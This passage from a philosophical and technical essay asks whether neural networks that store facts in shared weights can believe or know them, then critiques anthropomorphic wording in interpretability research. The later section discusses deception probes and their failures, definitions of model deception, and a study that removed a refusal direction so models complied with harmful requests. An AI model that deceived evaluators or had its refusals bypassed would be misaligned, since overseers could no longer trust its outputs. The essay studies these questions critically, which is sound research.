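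Yetman answers the harsher version by examining its best alternative, that a model only looks up memorised responses. After the researchers retrained the Othello network on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, 99.98 per cent of its moves in ordinary games were legal. In another study, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. The figure was 36 per cent when they shifted all the pairings but kept the relations between colours, and 13 per cent when they paired codes and names at random. A model that only looked up memorised pairs would have done worse after the shift.

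Flexible behaviour alone doesn't prove that a system represents something, as Yetman also says. A driver might reach an unfamiliar school with a map, or by a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. Interventions such as the edits to the Othello network's board are better evidence. The description "this square holds one of my pieces" predicted the results of those edits, and it covers thousands of positions that would each need a separate arithmetical explanation.

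Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and check against the model. The tiny networks that matched several algorithms at once suggest that a network may have more than one such explanation.

A milder sceptic can accept all these predictions but hold that representing something is nothing more than supporting them. The two sides then expect the same result from every experiment, so their dispute is about what to call the pattern. The sceptic still can't choose labels freely, because a label that wrongly predicts the effects of changing the state is bad even as a summary.

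## Philosophical argument: whether a network that stores facts in shared weights can know them

An activation vector may represent that a text is in French while the network processes that text, but the next input replaces it. Knowledge lasts longer than that, since people still know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris while they are asleep. In a network, only the weights last from one conversation to the next, and the same weights store a huge number of facts. Some philosophers have argued that a system like this has no beliefs. If they are right, it can't know anything in the ordinary sense either, because knowing something usually involves believing it.

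### An argument that such networks have no beliefs

The best-known version comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Their subject was the human mind, which connectionists hold to be a network of simple units. The philosopher van Gelder, in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, sets out their argument in three premises:

1. Beliefs, as people ordinarily understand them, are separate internal states that have a meaning and help to cause behaviour.
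2. Networks that store information in a widely distributed way contain no such states.
3. The human mind is a network of this kind.

It follows that there are no beliefs as people ordinarily understand them, a view called eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues defended only the claim that if the mind is such a network, there are no beliefs. They took no position on the third premise.

They call the first premise propositional modularity and support it with everyday examples. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train isn't running, and either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler's alibi is a lie. When he draws that conclusion, there seems to be a fact about whether he relied on the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. So a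 belief must be something that a person can lose without losing others, and that can affect their reasoning on some occasions but not others.

To support the second premise, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge sixteen sentences, ten true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five biases. Nearly every answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number affects many answers. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur played a part in a particular answer. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", the two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the second held the extra fact. In a semantic network, an older kind of model, each fact has its own node, and a programmer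 can add or delete a fact without changing the rest.

Even if a theory gets beliefs wrong, it doesn't follow that there are none. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that they don't exist. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, doesn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues thought that beliefs would also turn out not to exist because nothing in the network resembles them closely enough, though they admitted that this is a judgement call. Stich later gave up this inference in *Do True Believers Exist?*, where he argued that the reference of a term from a seriously mistaken theory is often indeterminate, in which case "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

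### What shared storage does and doesn't rule out

The second premise depends on what it means to store many things in the same place. Van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), treats superposition as the essence of distributed representation. In superposition, the same space represents many contents at once. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* gives his 1991 version, in which two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. The resources may be units, which hold different patterns at different times, or weights, which hold many associations at once. Superposition in this sense comes in degrees, because two items may share only some of their resources.

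Van Gelder's definition is weaker than superposition as interpretability researchers use the word. The rotated layer in the first section meets his definition because it uses the same two neurons for French and dogs, even though the two directions are at right angles and don't interfere. Inseparability doesn't follow from shared weights, so anyone who argues from shared storage also has to show that the facts are inseparable.

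A network with two weights is enough to see this. Suppose that any sentence about the Eiffel Tower produces the activation vector (0.6, 0.8), and any sentence about the Brandenburg Gate produces (0.8, −0.6). The output is the sum of the activations times the weights, with 1 meaning "Paris" and −1 meaning "Berlin". The network can store both facts by adding the first vector and subtracting the second:

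(0.6, 0.8) − (0.8, −0.6) = (−0.2, 1.4).

These weights give 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Brandenburg Gate. Each weight depends on both facts, so the storage is superposed in van Gelder's sense. But subtracting (0.6, 0.8) from the weights deletes the fact about the Eiffel Tower and leaves the other unchanged. It also makes sense to ask which fact produces a given output, because on a sentence about the Brandenburg Gate, the Eiffel Tower's part of the weights contributes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.

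Dividing (−0.2, 1.4) into two facts isn't arbitrary, even though countless other pairs of vectors have the same sum, because the two vectors used here are the ones the network produces when it processes text about the two landmarks. A more serious limitation is that two weights can keep only two facts perfectly separate. When there are more facts than dimensions, deleting one must disturb some of the others, though the disturbance can be very small in a wide layer. Nonlinear hidden units complicate matters further because contributions no longer simply add up.

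Paul Smolensky made a reply of this general kind in 1995, arguing that mathematical analysis can find belief-like states in properties of the whole set of weights, even if no single weight has them. His earlier work compares symbolic descriptions of the mind to classical mechanics, which is useful and approximately true although quantum mechanics is more accurate. Andy Clark's early reply appealed to cluster analysis, which groups inputs by the similarity of their hidden activations. Two networks with quite different weights can group their inputs in the same way, a similarity that a list of their weights doesn't show.

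Both replies place beliefs at a higher level of description than the weights. Williams and colleagues, who doubt that any one level is the real one, mention causal abstraction, a framework for specifying precisely when a high-level and a low-level description of a network are consistent. Without such a framework, a critic could fairly say that anyone can find beliefs in a network by choosing a convenient description.

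Ramsey and colleagues anticipated part of this. They conceded that each fact might have a hidden but separate encoding, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on their critics. That was reasonable in 1990. Researchers have since edited single facts in language models with limited effects on unrelated ones, and have found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact often have related meanings. These results are the sort of evidence that Ramsey and colleagues asked for, though they don't show that every fact is neatly separable. Observing that the weights look like a jumble is therefore no longer enough to support the second premise.

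### Which belief did the work?

Clark also proposed a way to identify which belief caused an action that doesn't require finding a separate state for each belief. A belief caused the action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help wouldn't have phoned without believing there had been a crash, but would still have phoned without believing that cats have fur.

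Stich objects that Clark's test gives the wrong result when either of two beliefs would have been enough to reach a conclusion. If Clouseau relied on his belief about the train, he might still have reached the same conclusion without it by remembering that the hotel was closed. The train belief would then fail the test even though it caused the conclusion.

The same thing can happen in the two-weight network. Suppose sentences about the Sacré-Cœur, a church in Paris, produce the vector (0, 1). The output is 1.4, so the network answers "Paris", although nobody taught it about the church. The fact about the Eiffel Tower contributes 0.8 and the fact about the Brandenburg Gate 0.6. Without the Eiffel Tower fact, the output would be 0.6 and the answer would still be "Paris". By Clark's test, that fact made no difference, although it contributed more than half of the output.

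Stich's objection works against the test but doesn't restore the argument against beliefs, because researchers can measure the two contributions in a real network by removing each one separately and then both together. They can't infer a separate store from a specific loss, so they have to examine the network to find out whether it has one. LibreTexts describes work by Martha Farah, who damaged distributed networks and found that they could lose one ability and keep another, as some patients with brain injuries do. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone replied in 2005 that such networks may contain more localised parts than people assume. They removed a network's hidden units one at a time and found that the more local a unit's function was, the more specific the loss.

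### Tacit knowledge

In 1990 Martin Davies proposed an account of tacit knowledge, which a system can have without containing written-out rules. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, places it between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement such as "Paris is the capital of France". It conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, for whatever reason. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, and its answers alone may not show which one it uses. Tacit knowledge also requires the rule to describe a structure inside the system that guides its behaviour.

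Gareth Evans, on whose work Davies built, illustrated the difference with a language of ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 sentences. One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence, while another has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both understand all 100 sentences. But if the second speaker forgets a name, they stop understanding the ten sentences that contain it, whereas the first speaker can forget one sentence and still understand the rest. The second speaker has tacit knowledge of what each name means, because one internal state explains their understanding of all ten sentences that use it.

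Davies sets three requirements, which Budding illustrates with a network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must have meanings, as sentences do.
- **Causal systematicity.** If several inputs follow a common pattern, such as all being about where the Eiffel Tower is, then a common cause inside the network must lead from each of them to its output.
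- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs must share a physical property that engages this common cause, for instance a unit that is active whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third requirement, and so can't be expected to meet the second. Smolensky had described a network in which coffee has no single representation, because the pattern for coffee in a cup differs from the pattern for coffee in other settings. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) describes a more extreme case, a network built by Jeffrey Elman in which every occurrence of a word has its own internal representation. If the patterns have nothing exactly in common, there is no guarantee that the same mechanism will handle them all.

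Budding replies that language models need only a weaker form of the third requirement. They represent similar inputs with similar vectors, and that similarity is enough to send the inputs through the same mechanism. For the second requirement, Budding relies on the fact-editing study by Meng and colleagues. The edits carried over to reworded questions and left most unrelated answers unchanged, as one would expect if the model's answers about each fact had a common cause.

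The argument from closeness is the weaker of the two. Budding attributes the grouping of similar inputs to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before the first block. But in a typical transformer, that layer gives a token the same vector in every sentence, and context enters only through attention. The word "Eiffel" therefore starts with the same vector each time, which is an exactly repeated property of the kind Davies required. The French nickname *la dame de fer* ("the Iron Lady") doesn't share that property, so the model would have to connect the two in later layers. Closeness doesn't guarantee a common mechanism either, since a neuron with a threshold can respond to one vector and not to a nearby one.

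The editing results are better evidence. They show that the reworded questions pass through a common point, though not that the original fact was stored there. A more direct test would remove the original fact and check whether the model then fails on all the reworded questions. Davies's account also allows for edits that don't carry over to the inverse relation, because it defines tacit knowledge relative to a pattern. A model may have it for "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" but not for "What is there to see in Paris?"

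A network with shared weights can still have tacit knowledge as Davies defines it. In the two-weight network, a single contribution to the weights explains every correct answer about the Eiffel Tower. Budding also requires that a common cause play no part in unrelated answers, and lists superposition among the reasons for caution. A network with overlapping storage can meet this stricter condition only to some degree. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, since a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it.

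### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

One can also reject the first premise, that beliefs are separate internal states. Van Gelder points out that if a mind turns out to contain no separate belief-like states, we could conclude either that there are no beliefs or that beliefs were never internal states. He prefers the second because it is much less disruptive.

On Gilbert Ryle's dispositional view, believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris means tending to act and speak in many ways that fit that claim. Someone with this belief would answer "Paris" when asked where the tower is, buy a ticket to France to see it, and be puzzled by a photograph of it beside the Colosseum. On Daniel Dennett's interpretationist view, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, along with suitable goals and other beliefs, is a good way to predict what it does. A complex mechanism has to produce the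 behaviour, but the belief is not a part of that mechanism on either view.

Clark's *Dealing in Futures* applies this to networks. The sentence "Pepa believes the sun will shine" describes Pepa's overall abilities and doesn't imply that her brain contains anything like a sentence. Brain injuries can break up abilities that seem unitary, such as recognising people, in ways that no one would have predicted from everyday psychology. Clark thinks that this fragmentation comes with complex behaviour and doesn't threaten beliefs. Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* also defends a reading of everyday psychology that the argument of Ramsey and colleagues doesn't apply to.

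Freedman and Toni tested a modest version of this idea in a study of how models choose between two options. They draw on Eric Schwitzgebel's "superficialist" view, which holds that stable patterns in a system's behaviour determine whether it believes something. In control trials, they replaced one attribute of a drug with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of its packaging. The models named the irrelevant attribute the most important in at most 0.3 per cent of their answers. This suggests that the models' priorities are systematic, but the evidence covers one kind of decision, not belief in general.

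A standard objection to such views comes from Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list. The machine behaves as if it had beliefs, but most people deny that it understands anything. A defender of Ryle could accept that the machine has beliefs. Anyone who denies this needs at least one requirement on the machine's internal workings. Davies's requirement of a common cause is a good candidate because it rules out the list without requiring each fact to be stored separately.

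The more practical difficulty with language models is that a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Someone who holds a dispositional view can say that such a model partly believes the claim, as people sometimes do, but then has no definite answer to whether the model knows where the tower is.

### From belief to knowledge

Knowledge seems to require more than belief. On the traditional analysis, someone knows a claim if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions aren't sufficient. In a similar case from Bertrand Russell, a man looks at a clock that, unknown to him, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, and he correctly believes that it is three o'clock. He has a good reason for his belief, but it is true only by luck. Friedl and colleagues note that no theory of knowledge has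 won universal acceptance since.

Justification is the hardest condition to apply to a network. If it means being able to give reasons, a model can give plausible ones, but they may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. If it means only that a reliable process produced the belief, as Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, researchers can test for it. A model that answers "Paris" for any French-sounding landmark is wrong about Mont-Saint-Michel and right about the Eiffel Tower only by luck, like the stopped clock. The two-weight network's answer about the Sacré-Cœur is a borderline case because it comes from similarity to another landmark. Whether it counts as knowledge depends on how often such similarity misleads.

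Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set aside the definition of knowledge and ask when an internal state of a language model counts as a belief. They propose four standards:

- **Accuracy.** The state should usually track the truth on subjects where the model has adequate information.
- **Coherence.** If the model gives "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" a probability of 0.95, it should give the negation 0.05, and "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and is made of iron" no more than 0.95.
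- **Uniformity.** The model should mark claims as true in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** Changing the state should change what the model goes on to produce.

When truth probes fail on negated sentences or on topics they weren't trained on, that is evidence against coherence and uniformity, though the probe may be at fault. Ramsey and colleagues required each belief to be separate from the others, but under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, all beliefs must share a way of marking claims as true. A direction that many facts share could therefore count in favour of belief.

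Most interpretability research finds concepts, such as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers calls for methods that find attitudes to whole claims, such as believing, wanting or assigning a probability, and that could eventually keep a running log of a system's thoughts. Active features for the Eiffel Tower and Paris don't show whether the model accepts that the tower is in Paris, doubts it or is only considering it.

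Adding feature directions together makes it harder to represent which thing goes with which. If a single activation vector were only the sum of the directions for the Eiffel Tower, Paris, Big Ben and London, it would be the same whether the model placed each landmark in its own city or swapped the cities. A transformer can avoid this problem by representing the landmarks at different token positions, or by using separate directions for "the location of the Eiffel Tower" and "the location of Big Ben". The model has to represent these pairings, but it doesn't need separate neurons for each claim.

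Murray Shanahan is more sceptical in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He argues that a bare language model only calculates which words are likely to come next. When it completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", it answers a question about the distribution of words in human text, not about the Moon. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopaedia does, but he argues that belief in the full sense requires the ability to check claims against the world and revise them. A larger system with a camera or other access to the world might have that ability.

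The argument is weaker if it relies only on the training task. Training rewards a network for predicting words but doesn't specify how the network predicts them, and the Othello network tracked a board to predict moves. Shanahan's point about revising beliefs is stronger, because a network could encode the world accurately and still have no way to discover that something had changed.

### Whether a part can know something

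Some sentences attribute knowledge to a part of a network, such as "The middle layers know where the Eiffel Tower is." In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Max Bennett and Peter Hacker argue that attributing knowledge to a brain makes no sense. They call the mistake the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for part. In their view, only a whole animal can know, believe or see, because the grounds for using these words lie in what the animal does and says, and a brain does not act or speak. They follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that such words apply only to living human beings and to what resembles and behaves like them.

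Bennett and Hacker's point is about meaning. Finding the exact neurons that store a fact would not show that those neurons know it, just as finding a car's engine would not show that the engine won the race.

Dennett drew a similar distinction in 1969 between explanations of persons and explanations of their parts. But his reply to Bennett and Hacker defends describing parts in weakened mental terms. Scientists explain an intelligent whole by dividing it into parts that each do something simpler, and they repeat this until the remaining parts are plainly mechanical. On this approach, a part may "sort of" know something, and saying so is useful if it helps us make predictions. Dennett adds that people extend ordinary words to new cases all the time, and that philosophers can't declare an extension meaningless by consulting past usage.

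Dennett's reply succeeds against the claim that such talk is always nonsense, since scientists can give a word a new use. But Bennett and Hacker had already considered that reply. They ask anyone who uses a word in a new sense to explain that sense and not to draw conclusions that depend on the old one. If a block turns the vector for "Eiffel Tower" into one that leads to "Paris", saying that the block "knows" where the tower is might mean only that changing the block changes the answer. It doesn't follow that the block believes anything, understands what a tower is or could tell anyone where the tower stands.

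The objection leaves open which whole has the knowledge. In a chatbot, the candidates include the network, the network together with its instructions and tools, and the character it presents to users. If the chatbot finds the tower's location with a search engine, the network may not know it even though the combined system gives the right answer. Bennett and Hacker would probably say that none of these knows anything unless it behaves enough like a living creature.

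The objection also works against the argument of Ramsey and colleagues. If only wholes have beliefs, we should expect to find no belief in any part of a network. Clark similarly concludes that a belief may belong to the whole organism in its surroundings.

### One fact under every account

A language model might usually answer "Paris" when people ask where the Eiffel Tower is, however they word the question, but sometimes leave the tower off a list of Paris's sights.

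| Account | What it requires | Verdict | Does shared storage matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate states (propositional modularity) | A state for this fact that can be lost or idle on its own | Unclear, since facts are only partly separable | Yes, if it makes facts inseparable |
| Tacit knowledge, Davies's version | A common cause, engaged by an identical property of the inputs | No, on Davies's view of such networks | Yes, if the patterns change with context |
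| Tacit knowledge, Budding's version | A common cause, engaged by similar inputs | Probably yes for reworded questions, but not for the list of sights | Only as a matter of degree |
| Justified true belief | Belief, truth and justification | Yes, if the model has beliefs and reliability is enough | Only if belief requires separate states |
| Dispositional | A broad tendency to act as if the claim were true | Partly | No |
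| Interpretationist | Attributing the belief predicts behaviour well | Yes for most purposes | No |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use | Open until someone tests this model | Only if interference spoils one of the four |
| Chalmers | A method that identifies the model's attitude to the claim | Open, as the methods are still immature | Only if the model loses track of which thing goes with which |
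| Shanahan | The ability to check and revise claims against the world | No for a bare model, possibly for a larger system | No |
| Bennett and Hacker | A whole creature that behaves as one that knows | No for any part, and probably no for the model | No |

Shared storage can rule out knowledge only on accounts that require a particular internal organisation, and even then only if the facts can't be separated from one another. On behavioural accounts, rebuilding the model with a separate set of neurons for each fact wouldn't change whether it knows those facts, provided it behaved in the same way. The change wouldn't matter on Shanahan's account either, because separate neurons wouldn't help the model to check anything.

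How separable a fact must be is also less clear than the example of Henry's keys suggests. Ramsey and colleagues allow that a belief may depend on a network of related ones, and nobody can believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing what keys are. If a model loses the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it should also stop answering that a visitor to the tower needs to travel to France. A test for separate beliefs therefore has to distinguish changes in what follows from the deleted fact, which are a sign that the fact functioned as a belief, from changes in unrelated answers, such as where Big Ben is. Only the unrelated changes, which are interference, support the claim that shared storage rules out separate beliefs.

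## Anthropomorphic language in interpretability research

Whether a model knows something depends on the account of knowledge, but interpretability papers often use the word without saying which account they mean. This habit predates interpretability research. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to build. Someone who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what they need to prove, and is the person most likely to be misled by the name. McDermott advised calling the loop something like G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it implements a part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell later listed the lure of such names among the common fallacies in thinking about AI, according to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

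Feature labels are usually better grounded than the name in McDermott's example, because researchers tend to choose them after seeing which texts activate a latent, whereas McDermott's programmer chose the name in advance. But those texts are evidence of the latent's subject matter, not of what the model is doing. The two are easy to confuse when a label names something the model could do, so an active "deception" latent is easily taken to mean that the model is deceiving someone. A label that names an object, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", doesn't invite this mistake.

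### From a direction to a claim about lying

The claim usually grows in four steps:

1. Researchers find a direction along which activations are higher for texts about lying than for other texts.
2. They label the direction "deception".
3. The direction becomes active while the model answers a user.
4. They report that the model knew it was lying.

Steps 1 and 3 are measurements. Step 2 replaces a description of some texts with a word for something an agent does, and step 4 takes that word literally. If the label had been "direction 34", the evidence would support only the claim that direction 34 was active, as it usually is on texts about lying.

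Step 4 requires much more than the first three steps. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues write that an agent deceives only if it misleads another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. Williams and colleagues add that philosophers usually require an intention to cause a false belief, and that lying also requires asserting something one doesn't believe. A model that writes dialogue for a dishonest character can go through steps 1 to 3 without meeting any of these conditions.

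Gupta and colleagues took two deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on honest replies that resembled deception. The probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100 per cent of replies in which the model answered sarcastically, played a game where only wrong answers count, or recited a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal. They flagged fewer than 36 per cent when the model translated or paraphrased a liar's words. When it played a medieval peasant with false beliefs, one probe flagged 96 per cent of replies and the other 4 per cent.

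The probes evidently respond to more than falsehood, since translated lies are as false as recited ones. In the published examples, the model added comments to its translations and paraphrases, which may have diluted the readings. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes.

Even a much better detector wouldn't justify step 4 by itself. Suppose one reply in 100 is a lie, and a detector catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest replies. Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged replies are lies.

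The title of Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper on truth probes, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, implies that the model lies. But the researchers trained the probes on true and false sentences that they supplied. The model hadn't asserted those sentences, let alone lied. The title also attributes knowledge to an internal state, which is the part-and-whole mistake that Bennett and Hacker describe.

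### How common the wording is

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured such wording in research abstracts. Their measure, AnthroScore, hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a language model called RoBERTa estimate which pronoun would fill the gap:

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)].

If "he" and "she" together get a probability of 0.3 and "it" gets 0.2, the score A is log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. A score above zero means the sentence describes the system more like a person than a thing. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero.

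| Abstracts | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints, January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those that mention large language models | over 40% | 48% |
| Computational linguistics papers, 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

The first row covers 158,847 abstracts and the last covers 41,836 from a different collection, so the gap between 11 and 34 per cent isn't a sudden jump. Within computational linguistics, interpretability had one of the three highest rates, along with ethics and dialogue systems, while syntax and semantics were among the lowest.

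The growth is clear, but its meaning is less clear. Some of the high-scoring verbs are common in writing about language models, and a chatbot does answer questions in a way that a grammar parser from 2007 didn't. Longer abstracts are also more likely to count. If each sentence has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above zero, a four-sentence abstract counts 19 per cent of the time and a six-sentence one 26 per cent. The measure also covers only descriptions of a "model", "system" or "network", so it can miss a phrase like "the deception feature".

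Ibrahim and Cheng are concerned less with anthropomorphic words than with the assumptions that accompany them. They identify five such assumptions, one for each stage of a model's development and use.

| Stage | Assumption | An alternative they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Methods that resemble human ones work best | Reasoning in activation vectors instead of words |
| Alignment | A safe model must reason about human values | Detailed rules for each role a model plays |
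| Evaluation | Tests for people also measure models | Tests aimed at weaknesses specific to models |
| Understanding behaviour | Human-like behaviour calls for human-like intentions or blame | Treating the behaviour as role-play |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Structured forms of input |

The fourth assumption matters most for interpretability because it turns a pattern in the output into a hypothesis about motives. The word counts don't show that researchers hold any of the five assumptions, so Ibrahim and Cheng use examples to support that claim. They also acknowledge that human-like methods, such as having a model reason step by step in words, have led to important advances. Their alternative to the fourth assumption, role-play, is itself a term from human psychology.

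### Whether the wording changes what readers think

Critics of anthropomorphic wording usually assume that it misleads people. Freire, Nahon and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) and found that few studies vary the wording directly. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell the effect of the words from the effect of a chatbot's voice, design or fluent answers.

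Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied the wording experimentally in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited the same articles into two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to the mechanisms behind the models. Other participants read one of two versions of articles about recommendation systems, and a fifth group read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. Before and after reading, the 815 people in the final sample answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

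For the two technologies combined, the results favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, they favoured no effect on seven, were inconclusive on five, and gave weak evidence of an effect on one, which was whether AI will match human teachers. The warnings did change opinions about safety testing and AI's effect on society, so a single reading session was enough to produce some detectable changes.

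This is evidence against large, immediate effects on the public, at least among the American participants Hou and colleagues recruited online. It doesn't rule out small effects or ones that build up over years. One study did find an effect: Petersen and Almor, cited by Freire and colleagues, found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided the blame for harm. None of this research tested the readers who matter most here, the researchers who see a label like "deception feature" and decide which experiment to run next.

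### Matching the words to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues don't want researchers to stop using such words. They propose tying them to three kinds of evidence:

- **Behavioural evidence** establishes how often a model's output meets a stated definition, in a stated setting and with a stated method of scoring.
- **Functional evidence** establishes that the behaviour reliably has some consequence, such as misleading people, whatever its cause.
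- **Causal-mechanistic evidence** establishes why the behaviour occurs, through interventions that test other explanations.

A study can have the third kind of evidence without the second. Readers take words like "deceives" as causal claims about a model's internals, but most studies offer only behavioural evidence. Gupta and colleagues recommend that authors state which kind of evidence they have and weaken any claim about intent that lacks causal support.

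They also want researchers to define the behaviour before testing for it, and their audit of DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios, shows why. In 27 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out the information the model was supposed to be hiding. In one version, the model is asked to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation but is not told that the donation never happened. A model that presents the certificate then counts as deceptive, though it may only have treated the certificate as genuine.

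Scoring can matter as much as the definition. Gupta and colleagues had automated judges rate the same answers for misalignment, meaning conflict with human values. The share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly on the threshold counted.

Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study as a good example of causal evidence. In it, Arditi and colleagues removed a "refusal" direction from several open models. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests hardly changed. But Gupta and colleagues also accept a prompt or a training signal as the cause, so causal evidence in their sense needn't identify an internal state. For example, a study could show that an instruction makes a model give false answers without showing that the model has the right ones.

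One objection is that waiting for such evidence could be dangerous if the risks are catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation. People can act on uncertain evidence without describing it as settled.

### What plain wording can miss

Researchers can also go wrong by refusing mental terms. Bender and Inie, in *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, argue that scientists and journalists should deliberately rephrase such terms, even if the result feels awkward. In an example from Freire and colleagues, one might write that a system's output contains the answer, rather than that the system "knows the answer".

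The new sentence is safer, but it makes a different claim. It would be true of a lucky guess but not of the model in *Inside-Out* that gave BMW as the maker of a Volvo bus while a probe ranked the correct answers highest. Similarly, researchers who call every false statement an "error" no longer distinguish a model that lacks the right information from one that has it but outputs something else, which is the distinction that research on lie detection is about.

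Mental terms can also give researchers ideas for experiments. Early studies of "introspection" in language models measured only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. Williams and colleagues describe how philosophers then pointed out an old distinction between having direct access to one's own states and inferring them as an outsider would. This led to a test of whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. A neutral name such as "self-report accuracy" would have been less likely to prompt that comparison.

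In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and similar emotions had similar representations. This pattern would have been hard to find or describe without words like "fear". Anthropic, which published the work, argues that understanding and monitoring its models requires some anthropomorphic reasoning, but that this reasoning should not be naively extended to subjective experience.

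The similarity to human psychology is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model learned from human writing, in which related emotions appear in similar contexts. The representations were also mostly local, meaning they tracked the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text instead of a lasting mood. "The model is afraid" would therefore mislead anyone who took it to mean a persistent state, whether or not the model feels anything.

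*Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that can deceive one another, defends mental vocabulary as an aid to prediction. Researchers who infer an agent's goal from the first half of its run can predict the second half far better than they could without inferring a goal. This is Dennett's approach, and it makes no claim about what the agent's states are like. *Trilemma* also admits that it is often hard to establish whether an agent held a specific belief at a given moment.

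Forecasting is a reasonable test for the word "goal". One could show two groups of forecasters the first half of a record of an agent's behaviour, tell only one group the supposed goal, and compare how accurately they predict the rest. If the group told the goal predicts better, the word is justified as a summary of the agent's behaviour. Applying the label "goal" to a direction inside the model would still need separate experiments.

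A mental term's efficiency is a good reason to use it, but only once a test has fixed its meaning. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse*, warn that words like "introspection" and "hallucination" often have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad human one. An author can then defend the narrow claim while readers remember the broad one.

Gupta and colleagues suggest two definitions of deception, and a model can meet one without meeting the other. By the first, a model deceives if it systematically produces outputs that make an evaluator less accurate. By the second, it deceives if it earns more reward by saying something false when the right answer is available to it. A model that has learned a false date and convinces an evaluator of it deceives by the first definition but not by the second. The second is closer to ordinary usage, but applying it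 requires evidence from inside the model.

### One sentence at six levels

One of the questions Williams and colleagues list for interpretability research is whether models represent properties of their users. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot "knows the user is a child". The table shows how this claim would be worded at each of the six levels of claim from the first section.

| Level | What the sentence would say | The experiment it needs |
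|---|---|---|
| 1. Encoded | The activations contain information about whether the user is a child | On chats from new users of known age, some decoder beats a guess based only on the share of children |
| 2. Readable | A linear probe at a named layer can tell children from adults with a stated accuracy | Test the probe on new topics, and compare it with a classifier that sees only the words and with a probe trained on random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks |
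| 3. Identified | This particular direction carries "the user is a child" | Recover the same direction from separate samples in which age varies independently of topic and spelling, and check the method on artificial data with a known direction |
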